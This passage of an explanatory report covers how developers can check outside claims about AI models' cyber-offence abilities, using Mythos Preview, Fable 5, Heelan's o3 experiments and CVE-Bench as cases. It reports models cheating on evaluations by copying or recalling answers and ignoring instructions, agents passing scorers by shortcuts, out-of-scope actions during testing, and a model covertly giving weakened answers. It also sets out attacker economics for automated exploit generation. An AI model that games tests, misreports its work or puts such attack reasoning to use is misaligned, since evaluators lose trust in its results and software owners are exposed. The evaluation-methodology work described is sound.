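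Carlini and colleagues were less careful about selection elsewhere. Human experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports on newly found flaws, and the paper used this to suggest that Mythos Preview had found over a thousand additional critical vulnerabilities. But the paper explains that the most severe findings go to the human experts first. If the 198 reports were chosen this way, they may not resemble the thousands of unreviewed reports.

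Selection can also make a model look weaker than it is. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched when Anthropic announced the model, so Carlini and colleagues couldn't describe them safely. They write that the exploits they could discuss were the simplest ones.

### When a low success rate is dangerous

A 2% success rate is dangerous if the attacker can easily tell successes from failures and loses little by failing. It is much less dangerous if the attacker has to examine dozens of plausible false leads, or if one failed attempt alerts the victim.

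Security researcher Sean Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (May 2025) illustrates the problem with false leads. Heelan had found a flaw by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. It was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. To test whether OpenAI's o3 model could find it too, he gave the model about 3,300 lines of relevant code, told it what type of flaw to look for, and ran it 100 times.

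o3 found the flaw in 8 runs and reported no bug in 66, and Heelan counted 28 false alarms. These add up to 102, so either one count is slightly off or some runs fall into two groups. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 found it in none. Heelan calls o3's result a two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7, but if the two models were equally good, o3 would still lead by at least this much about one time in nine by chance.

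Heelan then gave o3 a more realistic task, with about 12,000 lines of code, and ran it another 100 times. It found the original flaw only once. While reading the other reports, he noticed one that described a similar flaw he hadn't known about. This was a zero-day, and o3 had found it without a scaffold or tools. If o3 had a 1% chance per run of finding it, someone repeating all 100 runs would have a 37% chance of missing it.

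Heelan puts the ratio of true to false reports in the second test at roughly 1 to 50. Checking 50 reports at half an hour each would take 25 hours, and he had the advantage of already knowing the code. The data analyst in the inability argument by Goemans and colleagues probably could not have told which report to believe. o3 was already useful to an expert, though Heelan admits that with so many false reports he might not have read every one carefully.

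Automatic checking changes this a great deal. Carlini and colleagues used Address Sanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs, so the model could prove that a flaw was real before a person looked at it. They had earlier sent Mozilla, which makes Firefox, 112 bugs found by Claude Opus 4.6, and every one was genuine. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how quickly AI bug reports to open-source projects improved. Only a few months earlier, most had been like the ones that overwhelmed curl. However, Address Sanitizer can't detect flaws that cause no memory error, such as a login page that lets the wrong person in. For those, someone has to work out whether the program should have behaved that way.

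*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, January 2026) describes an experiment in which checking was automatic and reliable. Heelan asked agents built on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to exploit an unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. His test harness checked whether QuickJS then did something it normally couldn't, such as opening a network connection. The agents produced more than 40 different exploits across six scenarios with different defences.

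With a checker like that, an attacker can leave the agents running until one succeeds. A full-length Opus 4.5 run cost about $30, so even at a 2% success rate, an exploit would cost $1,500 on average, which many criminals could easily afford.

An attacker with many possible targets can do even better if any of them will do. Meir and colleagues study this with a measure called coverage@cost, the expected number of different problems solved for a given budget. They prove that when nobody knows in advance which problems are hard, the best way to spread repeated attempts is to try each problem once, drop the solved ones, and repeat with the rest. If each attempt had a 2% chance of breaking into a server, an attacker who did this with 1,000 servers would expect to break into 20 in the first round. The method keeps its advantage even when the checker makes mistakes, as long as its rates of false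 passes and false failures add up to less than 100%.

Breaking into a defended network is different, because the attacker has to explore it while the defenders may be watching. Heelan points out that one wrong action can end the operation. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success and a 10% chance of detection, and detection ends the attack. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker's overall chance of success is then 2 in 12, or about 17%. A claimant who ran 100 attempts in a sandbox with no defenders has measured only the chance of success per attempt.

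### Two bugs in Firefox

Even an average over hundreds of runs can depend on very few items. Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in Firefox 147, and the result became one of the best-known figures about the model.

According to the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic sorted crashes that Opus 4.6 had found into 50 categories. Mythos Preview had to turn one of the crashes into an exploit that copied a secret file. Five runs started from each category, for a total of 250. The target was Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox and some other defences, so a success was only part of what an attacker would need against the complete browser.

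Mythos Preview produced a full exploit in 181 of the 250 runs, or 72.4%. Almost every successful run used the same two bugs, which Mozilla had since fixed. Anthropic therefore repeated the test without the crashes from those two bugs. The system card presents the results in charts, which hugobowne's *Firefox 147* transcribes.

| Model | Full exploit, all bugs | Full exploit, two bugs removed | Full or partial, all bugs | Full or partial, two bugs removed |
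| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 4.4% | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | About 0% | 15.2% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 0% | 0.8% | 4.4% | 12.0% |

The 72.4% figure is weak evidence about how many flaws Mythos Preview can exploit. Anthropic counted four different flaws across both versions of the test. The figure is much better evidence that the model can pick out the easiest flaws among many, since it kept arriving at the same two from different starting points. That may be enough for an attacker, who needs only one working exploit.

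Some of the remaining crashes may be impossible for anyone to exploit, in which case the 4.4% figure would understate the model's ability. ExploitGym has the same problem. Its creators told Epoch AI that they think only 60–70% of its 898 flaws allow a full exploit in the default setting. Using the midpoint of that range, Mythos Preview's 157 successes are about 27% of the exploitable flaws, compared with 17% of all 898.

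The result also depends on what counts as success. With partial control included, Mythos Preview's score hardly changed when Anthropic removed the two bugs, so someone could report the second test as having a success rate of 85% or 4%. Sonnet 4.6 did better without the two bugs. Anthropic's explanation, based on a few logs, is that Sonnet recognised those bugs as promising but couldn't exploit them, and explored the other bugs more thoroughly once they were gone.

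Anthropic has kept using the test. Its system cards report 221 full exploits in 250 runs for Mythos 5 and 245 for Mythos 5.1. Neither account of the test includes a version without the two bugs, so the rise from 72% to 98% could mostly reflect greater reliability in exploiting the same two bugs. The ExploitBench benchmark gives better evidence of range. It covers 41 separate flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, with the engine's standard defences on, and Mythos 5 achieved a full exploit on more than half of them.

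### What to ask the claimant for

Any capability claim should include the number of attempts, counting runs that crashed and runs made while the prompt was still changing. It should also include results for each task, because an overall average would have hidden the two Firefox bugs.

The claimant should also have fixed the list of tasks and the test of success before starting. To prove this, the claimant could publish a cryptographic hash of the task list, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file, before the first run and release the list afterwards. Carlini and colleagues published hashes for reports on flaws that they couldn't yet disclose. A hash of the task list wouldn't prove that the claimant had reported every run, so the developer would still need the logs.

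The claimant should give the cost per success, including failed attempts. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in a run that cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that this number "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known which run would succeed. They made about a thousand runs for just under $20,000 in total. Those runs also produced several dozen other findings, so the cost was nearly $20,000 if only the most serious flaw counts, or a few hundred dollars per finding if they all do. Similarly, Heelan's successful run on his hardest QuickJS task cost about $50, but he was running four agents in parallel, so he put the true cost closer to $150. If people had to sort through false alarms, the claimant should include the cost of their time.

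Heelan would like AI companies to report, for their own tests, how many tokens they used to attack a difficult target and how many exploits they got, even if they got none.

Suppose the start-up that emailed about a zero-day in a web server replies that it made 300 runs, at $20 each, and got one exploit. The model may still have done it in 40 minutes, but the success cost $6,000 and the success rate was about 0.3%. If that is the true rate, the developer would need 898 runs, costing about $18,000, for a 95% chance of seeing another success, so it should start by testing the exploit the start-up already has.

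## Reproducing a result and checking that the success was real

Running the start-up's saved exploit against a fresh copy of the web server takes a few minutes and shows whether the exploit works. But the developer has to run the model to find out whether it wrote the exploit and could write one again.

### Rerun, rebuild or push harder

A developer can reproduce a result at three levels. The easiest is to rerun the claimant's set-up, with the same model version, prompts, scaffold and target. A more independent check is to rebuild the experiment from the claimant's description, using new code and a new test of success. The most demanding is to give the model more attempts, a bigger token budget, better tools or extra training than the claimant did.

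| Level | What a success shows | What a failure leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rerun the claimant's set-up | The claimant probably didn't invent the result, but a flaw in the set-up may have produced it both times | The model or its safeguards may have changed, or there were too few runs |
| Rebuild from the description | The result doesn't depend on an accident in the claimant's code | The description may omit something important |
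| Push harder | The model can do at least this much, and perhaps more than the claimant said | Still more effort might work |

Rerunning the original test is usually the best place to start because it needs the least new work. If the claimant keeps the prompts private, an outsider can only rebuild the test, as Rohlf partly did for one of the security flaws in the GPT-4 dispute.

Even when a test is public, an attempt to reproduce a result can go wrong because people run different versions of the test. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit real flaws in 40 web applications. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI uses only 34 of them and gives the model neither a description of the flaw nor the source code. A claimant who used all 40 and gave the model descriptions would be reporting a score on a much easier test with the same name.

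Pushing harder is the most relevant level for an inability argument because it tests the developer's elicitation. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* shows how much a token budget can matter. AISI limits its shorter cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens each to compare models over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

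At every level, the model should attack a copy of the target on a sealed-off network. AISI deliberately allowed internet access in one cyber test, and models took actions outside the test's scope.

### What a developer can see that an outsider can't

If the claimant used the model on the developer's servers, the session records may show which model answered and what a person typed during the run. But Anthropic, for example, required users of Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, so those records may be gone if a claim arrives two months after the run.

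A developer can also test the model without its safeguards. Anthropic found that without safeguards, Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of its cyber evaluations, but with safeguards the two performed about the same. Someone who compared only the public versions could have concluded that the new model was no better at hacking.

Outside evaluators often have to work with the public version of a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that this version's guardrails can hide the model's real abilities and its rate limits can prevent evaluators from making enough runs. The developer may also replace the public version before anyone can repeat the test.

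Some evaluators can't share their tests with the developer. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because Anthropic would have retained the foundation's private questions. An evaluator with hazardous biology questions might have to make the same decision.

With an open-weight model, the developer loses most of these advantages, although it may still know more about how to get the best performance from the model.

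### Which model answered?

The first check is whether the model named in the claim actually did the work. Even professional testers had trouble telling with Fable 5.

Anthropic's classifiers screened each request to Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains that what happened to a flagged request depended on how the tester accessed the model. Through the API, a flagged request got a refusal, and the tester could retry it on Opus 4.8, a less capable model. In Anthropic's own apps, including its coding tool Claude Code, Opus 4.8 answered automatically. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, so a tester who saved only the answers couldn't tell which model had written them.

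Estimates of how often this happened varied widely. Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions were affected on average. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares AI models, recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in about 8% of tasks in its general index and 9% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Evaluators using Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, reported refusals on about 35% of tasks. The testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. The average for ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to how often tests of dangerous capabilities will be affected, because these tests concentrate on the topics that the classifiers are designed to detect.

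Vals AI published one set of scores that included answers from fallback models and another that counted any task answered by a fallback model as a failure. It did the same for Fable 5.1, released in September (Vals AI, *Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026).

| Model and test | Score with fallback answers | Score with those tasks counted as failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5, Vals Index (a general composite) | 75.1% | 74.9% |
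| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.2% | 55.6% |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work at a computer terminal) | 85.0% | 79.0% |
| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench | 22.9% | 10.7% |

The 55.6% on GPQA Diamond doesn't mean Fable 5 was bad at science. If both scores come from the same run, Opus 4.8 correctly answered 37.6% of all the questions, and only 6.8% of the final answers were wrong. Even if all the wrong answers were Fable 5's, it was right on 89% of the questions it answered itself. Neither published score measures Fable 5's ability on the questions the classifiers blocked.

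SRE Bench shows how much a score can depend on how testers count tasks where fallback models helped. They helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The percentages imply that Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the other 67 by itself, or 42%, while the success rate on the assisted tasks was 16%. An honest tester could therefore report 42% by excluding the assisted tasks, 23% by counting every success, or 11% by counting the assisted tasks as failures. The 42% isn't a fair estimate for the whole test, since the tasks that triggered the safeguards may have been harder.

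A missing refusal message doesn't prove that the named model did all the work. *Claude Fable 5* (Compagna, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Endor Labs had the model work on 200 security fixes through Claude Code. Compagna inspected the conversations and found no refusals or cybersecurity flags. That finding may be correct, but anyone relying on the result should also check the separate log events, because Claude Code could switch models without a refusal.

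A model can also refuse partway through a task. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that in most of the biology benchmarks it describes, the majority of refusals came after the model had started its analysis, typically after it had executed four commands. A scorer that looks only at the final answer would record these refusals as failures of ability.

Under one of Fable 5's original restrictions, the model gave a deliberately weakened answer when it detected requests about cutting-edge AI development, without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Even that small share could have included most of a test of whether the model can do AI research. After researchers objected, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible.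 It then revised the system card to describe a switch to an Opus model instead of a weakened answer.

The cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic added when it restored Fable 5 also affected ordinary coding, so a July rerun might not have matched a June result. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reported that the model's score on a software engineering test fell about 10 points, to 54.8%. Almost all of the drop was in debugging from system records, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. The model's score on a separate test of professional work hardly changed.

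If the claim challenges an inability argument, the developer should test Fable 5 without its safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that bypassing the safeguards wouldn't settle how capable Fable 5 is, because the public can't use that version, but an inability argument is about what the model can do without them. If the claim challenges a control argument, the developer should test the public product, including answers from the fallback model, Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 did the dangerous task, the developer should also check whether the result contradicts its assessment of that model.

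### Two versions of Mythos Preview

A model can also change before its public release. Testers had access to two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, an early one and a stronger one that Anthropic gave to partners in April to secure their software.

AISI's scores for the two versions are easy to confuse because "3 of 10" appears in both sets. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the early version completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts and didn't complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial system. The later version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

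GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Someone who compared it with the early version of Mythos Preview could reasonably call the two equal, while someone who used the April version would disagree. Epoch AI thinks this explains part of the public argument about whether Mythos Preview was exceptional. Many of the first tests were also too easy to distinguish the April version from GPT-5.5, since both scored near the maximum.

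By themselves, the scores on The Last Ones are weak evidence that the later version was better. If the two versions were equally good, the later one would still lead by at least this much nearly one time in five. Epoch AI bases its conclusion on about fifteen benchmarks. It estimates that the April version was seven months ahead of the previous trend and that GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

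AISI noted that the early version got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary computer network, so its failure also revealed little about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

A developer should check which version of the model its own assessment covered. If it tested an early version and released a later one, the early version's low score and a claimant's success with the released version could both be correct. The inability argument would still fail, because it relied on evidence about a different version.

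### Did the model complete the task?

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for trusting a success. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to test, so the task must not allow a shortcut to the answer. Outcome validity means that the scorer reports a success if and only if the agent completed the task. A scorer that passes wrong answers fails this second condition.

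CVE-Bench had both problems. In one type of task, the agent had to make a web application send a request to a forbidden server, but the scorer checked only whether anything had contacted that server. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang report in *CVE-Bench v2.0* that they became suspicious when an agent using GPT-4o, a fairly weak model, kept succeeding at one of the more complex tasks. They found that the agent was contacting the server directly over the test's internal network instead of attacking the application. When they made the server accept traffic only from the application, success rates fell by up to 10%.

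Another type of task involved extracting information from a database by making it pause and measuring the delay. The scorer checked the database's log for a pause command. But a database can log a command without running it, for example when an earlier condition is false and it skips the rest, so agents could pass without causing any delay. Version 2.0 requires the agent to retrieve data from a particular column, which reduced success rates by up to 32.5%.

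Those percentages probably refer to the affected tasks rather than the whole benchmark. The database fix affected nine of the 40 tasks, so it could lower the overall score by at most 22.5 percentage points. The server fix affected three, for a maximum of 7.5 points. The reported drops are larger than both limits.

Zhu and colleagues developed the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from existing benchmarks and their own experience. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found that seven violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity. In one airline customer service test, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks, because the correct response to those requests was to leave the booking unchanged. In SWE-Lancer, a software engineering test, an agent could score 100% by replacing the test files.

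Errors in a test can also hide a model's ability. OSWorld tests whether agents can use a computer, but changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section. Zhu and colleagues estimated that this lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points.

Several checks from this work are easy enough to use on a single outside claim. The developer can confirm that an agent that does nothing fails the task and that a known solution passes. If the agent must find a secret, the developer can generate a new one for each run so that the agent can't have memorised it. The developer can also look closely at a model that passes hard tasks while failing easy ones.

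A test of the start-up's claim could require the exploit to retrieve a fresh secret that only the web server can read. Once the server's maintainers have fixed the flaw, the developer should also try the exploit on the repaired version. If it still works, it may be using a different flaw. CyberGym, a test in which models write inputs that crash programs, uses a similar control, counting a crash only if the same input doesn't crash the repaired program. Epoch AI notes that leading models can crash the program more than 95% of the time if crashes from any flaw count.

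### Reading the logs

Even a sound scorer doesn't always show how the agent reached the answer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, treats a solution as cheating if it bypasses what the evaluator meant to measure. The agent doesn't have to break an explicit instruction or understand that it is doing anything wrong. If a test is supposed to measure hacking, finding the answer on a website defeats its purpose even if the evaluator forgot to forbid it.

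According to NIST, CAISI found that GPT-5 used answers or walkthroughs from the internet to solve tasks in Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, in three cases, and OpenAI's o3 did so in one. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports higher rates of attempted cheating in AISI's cyber evaluations, from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

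If one run in 100 contains a copied answer, someone who reads ten randomly chosen logs has a 90% chance of missing it. NIST recommends using AI tools to help review large collections of logs. For a capability claim, the developer should have a person read the log of every success, since there may be only a handful, and should also sample the failures. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 test logs for OpenAI's o1 that found refusals and faults in tool use.

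A model can recall an answer from its training data even without internet access. Compagna judged that Fable 5 had cheated on 38 of the 200 security fixes. In 33 of these cases, the model seemed to have recalled the published fix. In four, it found a repaired copy of the code on the test machine, and in one, it looked in the project's history despite an instruction not to.

One recalled fix matched the published version character for character, including unusual comments. Another cited a CVE number that appeared nowhere in the task or the code. Similarity alone doesn't prove recall, since two good programmers may fix a simple flaw in the same way. Compagna left open whether two other fixes were recalled, because they resembled the published versions but the model seemed to derive them in its reasoning. Endor Labs sells security products, but its examples are specific enough for others to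 check against the published code.

An exploit that the model remembers from training or copies from the web may still help an attacker, but it is poor evidence that the model could exploit a flaw disclosed last week. To test that, the developer should turn off web access and use flaws published after the model's training data ended.

Hidden human help is harder to detect because it may have happened outside the log. The developer should look for messages typed during the run, long unexplained gaps, and commands that the model didn't issue. It should also compare the prompts from different runs. If the prompt for run 40 names the faulty function and the prompt for run 1 doesn't, someone learned where the flaw was in between. The claimant may have seen this as ordinary debugging and sincerely described the final run as autonomous. (The next section covers how to measure the effect of hints.)

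### When the claimant won't share everything

A developer needs the claimant's prompts, code and logs for most of these checks, but the claimant may have a good reason to keep some of them private. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that NeurIPS, a major AI conference, limit how strong a paper's safety claims can be based on how much others can examine.

| Disclosure | What others can examine | What the claim can support |
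| --- | --- | --- |
| Public | Prompts, code, scoring rules, data or safe substitutes, and the exact model version | An ordinary empirical conclusion |
| Controlled | Confidential reviewers see the sensitive material; the public gets a summary, the reasons for redactions and the scope of the review | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Restricted | Only the claim and the reasons why even confidential review isn't possible | Background information, but no conclusion that a model has crossed a threshold or is safe to release |

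The proposal mainly addresses developers' safety claims, but it would suit outsiders' claims too. In the GPT-4 case, a confidential reviewer could have read the unpublished prompts, checked the logs for copied exploits and published a short statement about what the agent did. That would have moved the claim from the restricted tier to the controlled one without releasing anything useful to attackers.

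Vishwarupe and colleagues would also require a scope statement specifying which version of the system the researchers tested, whether they tested it offline or in live use, which other components were present and what remained uncertain. For Fable 5, a good scope statement would have shown whether Opus 4.8 answered any of the questions.

Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest starting confidential review with a pilot of at most five papers a year and a panel of five to seven independent academics and staff from government AI institutes. They acknowledge that few people are qualified and that many have links to the companies. To limit conflicts of interest, reviewers would have to withdraw if they had worked with the people under review in the previous five years. Most outside claims would therefore need a less formal arrangement, such as a reviewer whom both the claimant and the developer trust.

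The tiers limit what someone can conclude in public, and a developer shouldn't use them as an excuse to ignore a report. A claim with no supporting material can still be true, and the developer may be able to test it privately. The same limits should apply to the developer's reply. If the developer says it couldn't reproduce a result but won't disclose its method to anyone, readers have no more reason to accept that statement than the original claim.

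One remedy is to give outside evaluators better access. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, which combine access to the model with information about it:

- **AL1.** Evaluators can send requests and read the outputs, and they receive minimal information about the model.
- **AL2.** They also get limited access to the model's internal workings, can train it on their own data, and receive substantial information about how the company tested it.
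- **AL3.** They get full access to the internal workings and comprehensive information, such as complete evaluation reports.

An evaluator could check a refusal problem like Fable 5's without seeing inside the model. Charnock and colleagues classify access to versions without refusal training, and the ability to switch off safety classifiers, as black-box access, in which evaluators see only inputs and outputs. Deeper access matters more when the claimant used fine-tuning, or when an evaluator suspects that ordinary prompts aren't revealing what the model can do.

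Evaluators need time to build and debug their tests. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. Charnock and colleagues recommend keeping older versions of a model available so that others can repeat a test after an update.

With wider access, an evaluator could leak company secrets or misuse a model that has no safeguards, and the developer's staff would have to supervise the work. Charnock and colleagues think that temporary accounts, access records and other practices from established industries can probably control these risks. Their proposals mostly concern evaluations before release, but a developer could use the same arrangements to let a third party settle a disputed claim.

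### Reporting a failed reproduction

A failed reproduction shows that one team didn't get the result with one set-up. The claimant may have used a different version, a better prompt or a larger token budget, or the developer may have done too few runs to see a rare success.

The developer should therefore report what it tried in enough detail for someone to spot the difference. For the start-up's claim, the report might read:

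Between 2 and 9 November, we ran the same model version 150 times with safeguards off, using the start-up's scaffold and our own prompts. No run produced a working exploit. A known solution passed our test, so the test could detect a success. If the runs were independent, the results are compatible with a success rate of up to about 2% in this set-up. We did not have the start-up's original prompts and have not tested larger token budgets.

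This is more useful than "we could not reproduce the claim", and it doesn't accuse the start-up of anything. The developer should send the start-up a draft, since the start-up may immediately notice a missing tool or a wrong setting. If the start-up then supplies the original prompts, the developer can run the test again.

Repeated failures to reproduce a result can make the claim less likely, but to refute it the developer needs evidence about the original run, such as a log showing that the agent copied the exploit from a website or that a person supplied the crucial step. A claim can also be false when the agent succeeds repeatedly. The GPT-4o agent in CVE-Bench passed its test consistently, and the researchers discovered the error only when they examined how it had passed.

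## Testing whether the capability comes from the model: the Mythos replications

If the start-up sends its original prompts and the developer's reruns now succeed, the developer knows that the set-up as a whole can exploit the web server, but still has to find out which part was responsible for the success. The prompt may have contained the answer, the scaffold may have run an existing tool that found the flaw, or a person may have picked out the one file worth reading.

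The source of the capability matters even if attackers can copy the whole set-up. If the result depended mostly on a free scaffold, weaker models may produce it too, including some that the developer released with few safeguards. If it depended mostly on an expert's help, it is poor evidence about what a novice could do.

### Four controls

The developer can start by listing the hints in the prompt, meaning anything the attacker in its risk model wouldn't know, such as the type of flaw, the function that contains it, or the fact that there is a flaw at all. Then it reruns the test with one hint removed at a time. Removing one hint may change nothing because another is enough on its own, so the developer should also test each hint alone, adding it to a prompt that has none. If a hint raises the success rate from 40% to 80%, the developer needs about 23 runs with the hint and 23 without it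 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The next step is to run a weaker model in the same scaffold. If it does equally well, either it also has the claimed capability or the hints made the task trivial for both models.

The developer should also run the scaffold without any model, replacing the model's answers with a fixed reply and leaving any conventional scanning tools on. If a script that always answers "vulnerable" gets full marks, the test doesn't measure the ability to find vulnerabilities. The developer can measure the human contribution by giving someone with the attacker's skills the same tools and time but no model.

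The last control is harmless code, ideally a repaired version of the flawed code. A model that reports a flaw in both versions hasn't shown that it can recognise the flaw.

### Anthropic's claim and AISLE's

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and restricted it to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Others used two flaws from the announcement as test cases. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, which copied network data into a fixed-size space without checking that it fitted. An attacker could use it to take over a file server. The other, in OpenBSD, let an attacker crash a machine. It was much subtler, because three separate oddities in the code had to combine.

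Carlini and colleagues had given Mythos Preview the source code and asked it, more or less, to find a vulnerability. The model ranked the files by how promising they looked, and each copy then focused on a different file. The model could run the program to test its ideas. On FreeBSD, it went through hundreds of files in several hours and wrote a working exploit without human help.

They also swapped models in some of their tests. In one, they ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source projects and graded the resulting crashes on a five-level scale. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, while Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview reached the highest level, full control of the program, ten times, and the older models never reached it.

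Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, soon argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap, open-weight models that were already public could recover much of the same analysis. If he was right, withholding Mythos Preview would keep less capability from the public than Anthropic suggested.

Fort gave eight models the FreeBSD function that contained the flaw, told them the function handled network data, and asked for a security assessment. Each model answered once, without tools. All eight found the flaw, including gpt-oss-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

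On the OpenBSD function, only gpt-oss-120b recovered the full explanation. Kimi K2 recovered part of it, and Qwen3 32B, which had done well on FreeBSD, labeled the code robust. The OpenBSD prompt contained a strong hint. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a security tester, points out that the prompt told the models to consider what happens when sequence numbers wrap around, which is one of the three oddities.

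Nobody built an exploit in these tests. Fort asked the models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but he first told them which standard defences were missing, and then credited them with recognising this. Mythos Preview had to discover this without being told. When Fort asked how to fit a long attack into a small space, none of the models proposed Mythos Preview's solution. Several proposed alternatives, which he didn't test.

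The first version of Fort's post had no harmless-code control for FreeBSD. Chase Brower, a reader on X, gave gpt-oss-20b the repaired function and found that it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran the control and published the results, and most of the models did poorly. Six models, each run three times on each version, flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs and the repaired code in 12 of 18.

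A flag was only 1.5 times as likely on the flawed code as on the repaired code, so it is very weak evidence of a flaw. gpt-oss-20b flagged both versions in every run, so its answers didn't distinguish between them. gpt-oss-120b got all six runs right. But when Fort tested a harmless piece of Java that looks vulnerable, gpt-oss-20b was right and gpt-oss-120b was wrong, so one harmless sample isn't enough to establish which model to trust.

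Fort was open about most of these limits. He called the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an autonomous scan, and said Mythos Preview was almost certainly very capable. Some coverage went further than he did. The Decoder headlined its article *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, though the article itself said that the replications didn't dispute the model's overall performance.

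### How much searching each test left to the model

Two more security companies tested the same flaws that spring and seemed to reach opposite conclusions. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reported that none of five models, three flagship and two open, could find the flaws "without extremely revealing hints". Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reported success with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6.

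The tests differed most in how much code the model had to search. The table runs from the most searching to the least.

| Test | What the model had to search | What else it got |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini and colleagues | A whole project, one file per copy of the model | Could run the program; many runs |
| Semgrep, whole file | One file, chosen by Semgrep | An instruction to find the vulnerability |
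| Vidoc Security | One file, chosen by Vidoc and split into chunks by the model | A separate agent for each chunk, which could read other files |
| Semgrep, one function | The flawed function | An instruction to find the vulnerability |
| Fort | The flawed function | Background on the code and, for OpenBSD, the wraparound hint |

Semgrep and Vidoc both tested Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so their results for those two models are the easiest to compare. The table below counts a Semgrep FreeBSD run as a success if the model named the right function as its main finding and explained at least part of how the flaw worked. It counts a Semgrep OpenBSD run as a success if the model identified all three oddities. Vidoc counted a run if the model reached the same underlying flaw.

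| What the model had to search | FreeBSD, Opus 4.6 | FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 | OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 | OpenBSD, GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole file (Semgrep) | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| File in chunks (Vidoc) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One function (Semgrep) | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

For FreeBSD, nearly all of the disagreement comes from how much searching the models had to do. The two models together succeeded in 2 of 16 runs on the whole file, 6 of 6 on the file in chunks and 16 of 16 on the single function. They could recognise the flaw but usually missed it when given the whole file. Opus 4.6 mentioned the right function in seven of its eight whole-file runs, but only after naming a different bug.

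Searching explains less of the OpenBSD results, where Opus 4.6 did better on Vidoc's chunks than on Semgrep's single function. Scoring probably explains part of the difference. In the seven single-function runs that fell short of Semgrep's top score, Opus 4.6 still identified two of the three oddities, and Vidoc might have counted those answers as passes. Vidoc's agents could also look up definitions elsewhere in the code. GPT-5.4's failure in Vidoc's test is harder to explain, but each model planned its own chunks, so GPT-5.4 may have divided the file badly.

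Semgrep's scores also suggest how much Fort's hint revealed. In 40 runs on the OpenBSD function, the five models noticed a missing range check 32 times but the wraparound problem apparently only 4 times. Fort's prompt supplied the part that models usually miss. Even so, only one of his eight models explained the whole flaw, so Semgrep overstated the case when it wrote that models can reliably find the flaw from such a description. Neither company reports testing the same model with and without the hint, though doing so would have taken only a few dozen cheap requests.

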